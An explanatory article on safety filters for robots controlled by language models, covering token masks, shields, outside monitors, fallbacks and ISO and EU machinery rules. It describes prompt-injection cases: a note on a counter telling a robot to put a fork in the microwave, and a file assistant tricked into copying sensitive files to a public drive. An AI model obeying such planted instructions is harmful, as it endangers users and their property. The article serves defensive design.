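The filter and the executor are often separate programs, and an update to one can break the match between them. One version of the household robot used digits in place of words, so "5 3" meant "pick apple". Suppose an update adds a skill to the executor's list and shifts the numbers, so "5 3" now means "pick knife". The filter still passes "5 3" because the sequence is on its own list, but the robot picks up a knife.

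Generating both lists from the same file prevents this mistake. Engineers can also run every listed sequence through the executor's decoder and compare the results with the intended commands. This is easy for 70 skills but impossible for all 72 quadrillion movements of a robot with seven dimensions and 256 bins in each. If each dimension has its own decoder, however, 1,792 checks cover every bin.

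### When the room has changed

Yang and colleagues write that the Safety Chip can detect any violation in advance if it has perfect information about the current state and the effects of actions. In their tests on the real robot, they also assumed no mechanical failures.

In a home, information goes out of date quickly. A FAST-based model can take 750 milliseconds to write one second of motion. While the model is writing, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than a metre, so a movement that was permitted when the model began may no longer be permitted when the arm starts to move. A second check just before the movement shortens the delay between checking and moving, and a safety margin can cover what remains.

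Software can also filter actions by assuming the worst about what will happen next. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such filters, called shields, for small grid worlds. In one, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield accounts for the worst moves the opponent could make. The agent can then learn its task during training without having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

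In another of these worlds, the agent has to cross slippery ground near lava. Requiring zero risk there could rule out every useful action. The experiments compare shields with different risk thresholds. Such thresholds have to be set according to the length of the task. If every step carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of an accident within a hundred steps is about 63%.

Even a worst-case guarantee covers only events that the model of the world includes. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the water tank's shield using a game, which the controller wins if anything happens that their model rules out, such as a leak faster than one litre per second. The controller wins in these cases because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. After such a leak, the shield keeps running, but the proof no longer applies. A designer could have the software raise an alarm when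 its observations stop matching the model.

### When no command is allowed

If the mask removes every option, the result depends on the value it gives to the logits of invalid actions. With minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero, which usually causes a visible error. Huang and Ontañón's large negative number causes no error. If all four actions in their example were invalid, all four logits would be −100 million, and softmax would give each action a probability of 0.25, so the agent would choose a forbidden action at random. The software has to check whether any option remains before it applies softmax, and switch to a fallback if none does.

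The simplest fallback is to stop, which is what the Safety Chip does if it can't get a new plan from the language system it supervises. A robot vacuum can usually stop without causing harm, but stopping is unsafe when the situation gets worse on its own. Leaving the water tank's valve closed can let the tank run dry, so the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A household robot that stops may block a fire exit, leave a pan on a hot stove or keep a person's fingers trapped in its gripper. A legged robot may fall if its motors lose power.

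Each task may therefore need its own fallback, such as "turn off the stove, put down the pan and wait". The robot also has to be able to complete the fallback from every state the filter lets it reach. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to start braking long before it reaches the edge.

Asking a person is another option, but the robot needs a safe way to wait for the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

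### Checking the command outside the model

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks the requests programs make. The concept dates from the early 1970s and has three requirements. The monitor must check every request, the programs it restricts must be unable to change it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely.

A mask inside the model's generation software may not meet these requirements. It runs alongside the code that loads the weights, manages memory and selects tokens, and a software update or a changed setting could switch it off. For the household robot, an outside check could be a table of 70 commands on the robot's own controller. People can inspect the whole table, and it works however the model splits words into tokens. If the check comes after decoding, it can also catch an unlisted command caused by a mismatch, such as "pick knife"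 in place of "pick apple". It can also use sensor readings taken just before the robot moves.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two versions of their shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it's unsafe. Both enforce the same rules, but the post-posed shield also works with an already trained agent, without changing it.

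If the agent is still learning, its designers must decide how to reward an unsafe action that the post-posed shield replaced. They can penalise the unsafe choice, which teaches the agent to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Or they can give the unsafe choice the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep making it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

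Unlike a simple outside check, masking can help a model learn, as it did for the household robot, and it avoids the retries that follow rejected outputs.

A mask can also look further ahead while the model is writing. Meta-Ctrl, by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, uses a hidden Markov model, a simpler probability model, to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to a valid ending. On one household planning benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using this method beat every model on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Those are older models, but the comparison with the larger Llama suggests that the method can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

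Kapoor and colleagues object that changing an action after the model has chosen it can force the robot into safe actions the model considered unlikely. It can also leave the model's record of past actions out of step with what the robot did. Both problems can be solved without a mask. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. For a model that always takes its most probable action, this gives the same choice as masking. The software can also add the action the robot carried out to the model's record. SafeDec's small advantage over a fallback filter therefore probably doesn't come from where the check takes place.

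A robot can use both a mask and an outside check, and the check may take very little time. SafeDec's rule evaluation, for example, adds about a hundredth of a millisecond per step. *SLoSa* (2026) combines the two ideas differently, by training a small planner on feedback from a formal verifier and keeping the verifier in use afterwards. The training reduces how many tokens the planner uses to repair rejected plans.

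*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) goes further and divides the robot's policy into two parts, because current tools can't verify a policy built around a large model. One part compresses the camera image and the instruction into a few numbers. A separate safety module combines these with simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the final action. This design suits rules about collisions, but it wouldn't help with the fork in the microwave unless a sensor could detect metal.

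### Limiting who can influence the choice

A filter limits which commands the model can issue, but not what influences its choice among them. If someone leaves a note on the counter telling the robot to put a fork in the microwave, the robot might read the note through its camera and obey it, using only commands the filter allows.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the action-selector pattern to prevent this kind of attack. The model translates a person's request into one or more predefined actions, and nothing the actions return reaches the model. A customer service chatbot built this way might have three actions, one of which fetches a link to the customer's last order. Instructions hidden in the company's data can't manipulate the model, because it never reads the data.

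The drawback is that the designers have to do most of the work in advance. The file assistant, for example, would lose most of its ability to find files from a vague description. A robot that searches a house also needs feedback from its camera. SayCan nearly fits the pattern because its language model receives no images, and the camera affects the choice only through the estimated chance of success. Instructions written on a note on the counter therefore can't reach the language model, although something in the image could still distort the estimate.

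Plan-then-execute is a less strict pattern in which the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. The data can't add an action, but it can change the details of one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant whose plan is limited to finding and moving files could still be tricked into copying sensitive files to a public network drive. On a robot, a note couldn't add "turn on microwave" to the plan, but it might change which object the robot puts inside.

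Neither pattern stops a user from requesting a harmful action that is on the list.

### What machine-safety rules require

Industrial robots already have safety functions that work independently of the program that plans their movements. The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, and its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers the robot itself. According to a summary of the standard, Part 1 includes mechanical and software limits on motion, limits on power and force, and monitoring of the robot's speed and its distance from people. It also includes monitored standstill, which checks that a stationary robot stays still, and procedures for verifying that safety measures work under specified conditions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only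 a few in 2011.

These limits apply whether a language model or an ordinary program issued the command, so they are closer to an outside check than to a token mask. They also address only some hazards. A force limit can make a collision less harmful, but it won't stop a robot from gently putting a fork in the microwave. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete applications, since the dangers depend on what the robot is used for. Part 1 also excludes household products and service robots that the public can access, so it wouldn't cover most of the robots in the studies above.

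The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which has a broader scope, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. (The original text said 14 January, but it was later corrected, according to IBF Solutions.) Machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

The Regulation requires control systems to be safe and reliable, and requires protection against corruption, including software tampering. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A list of commands could help define the task, and regions like SafeDec's could define the space. It isn't obvious, though, whether a language model with fixed weights counts as self-evolving.

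CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for these provisions to be postponed, and IBF Solutions gives the proposed new date as 11 December 2027. The EU amended the Regulation through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published three days later, still gives January 2027 as the general start date.

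The amendment changed how the Regulation fits with the EU's AI Act. Both laws could apply to a machine with an AI safety component, such as a vision system that detects people. To avoid this overlap, the EU now regulates such machines mainly through the machinery rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the level of protection must stay equivalent. Until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take the state of science into account. A manufacturer that relies on a token filter would probably have to show that the filter works and justify its assumptions about the sensors, the fallback and the written rules.
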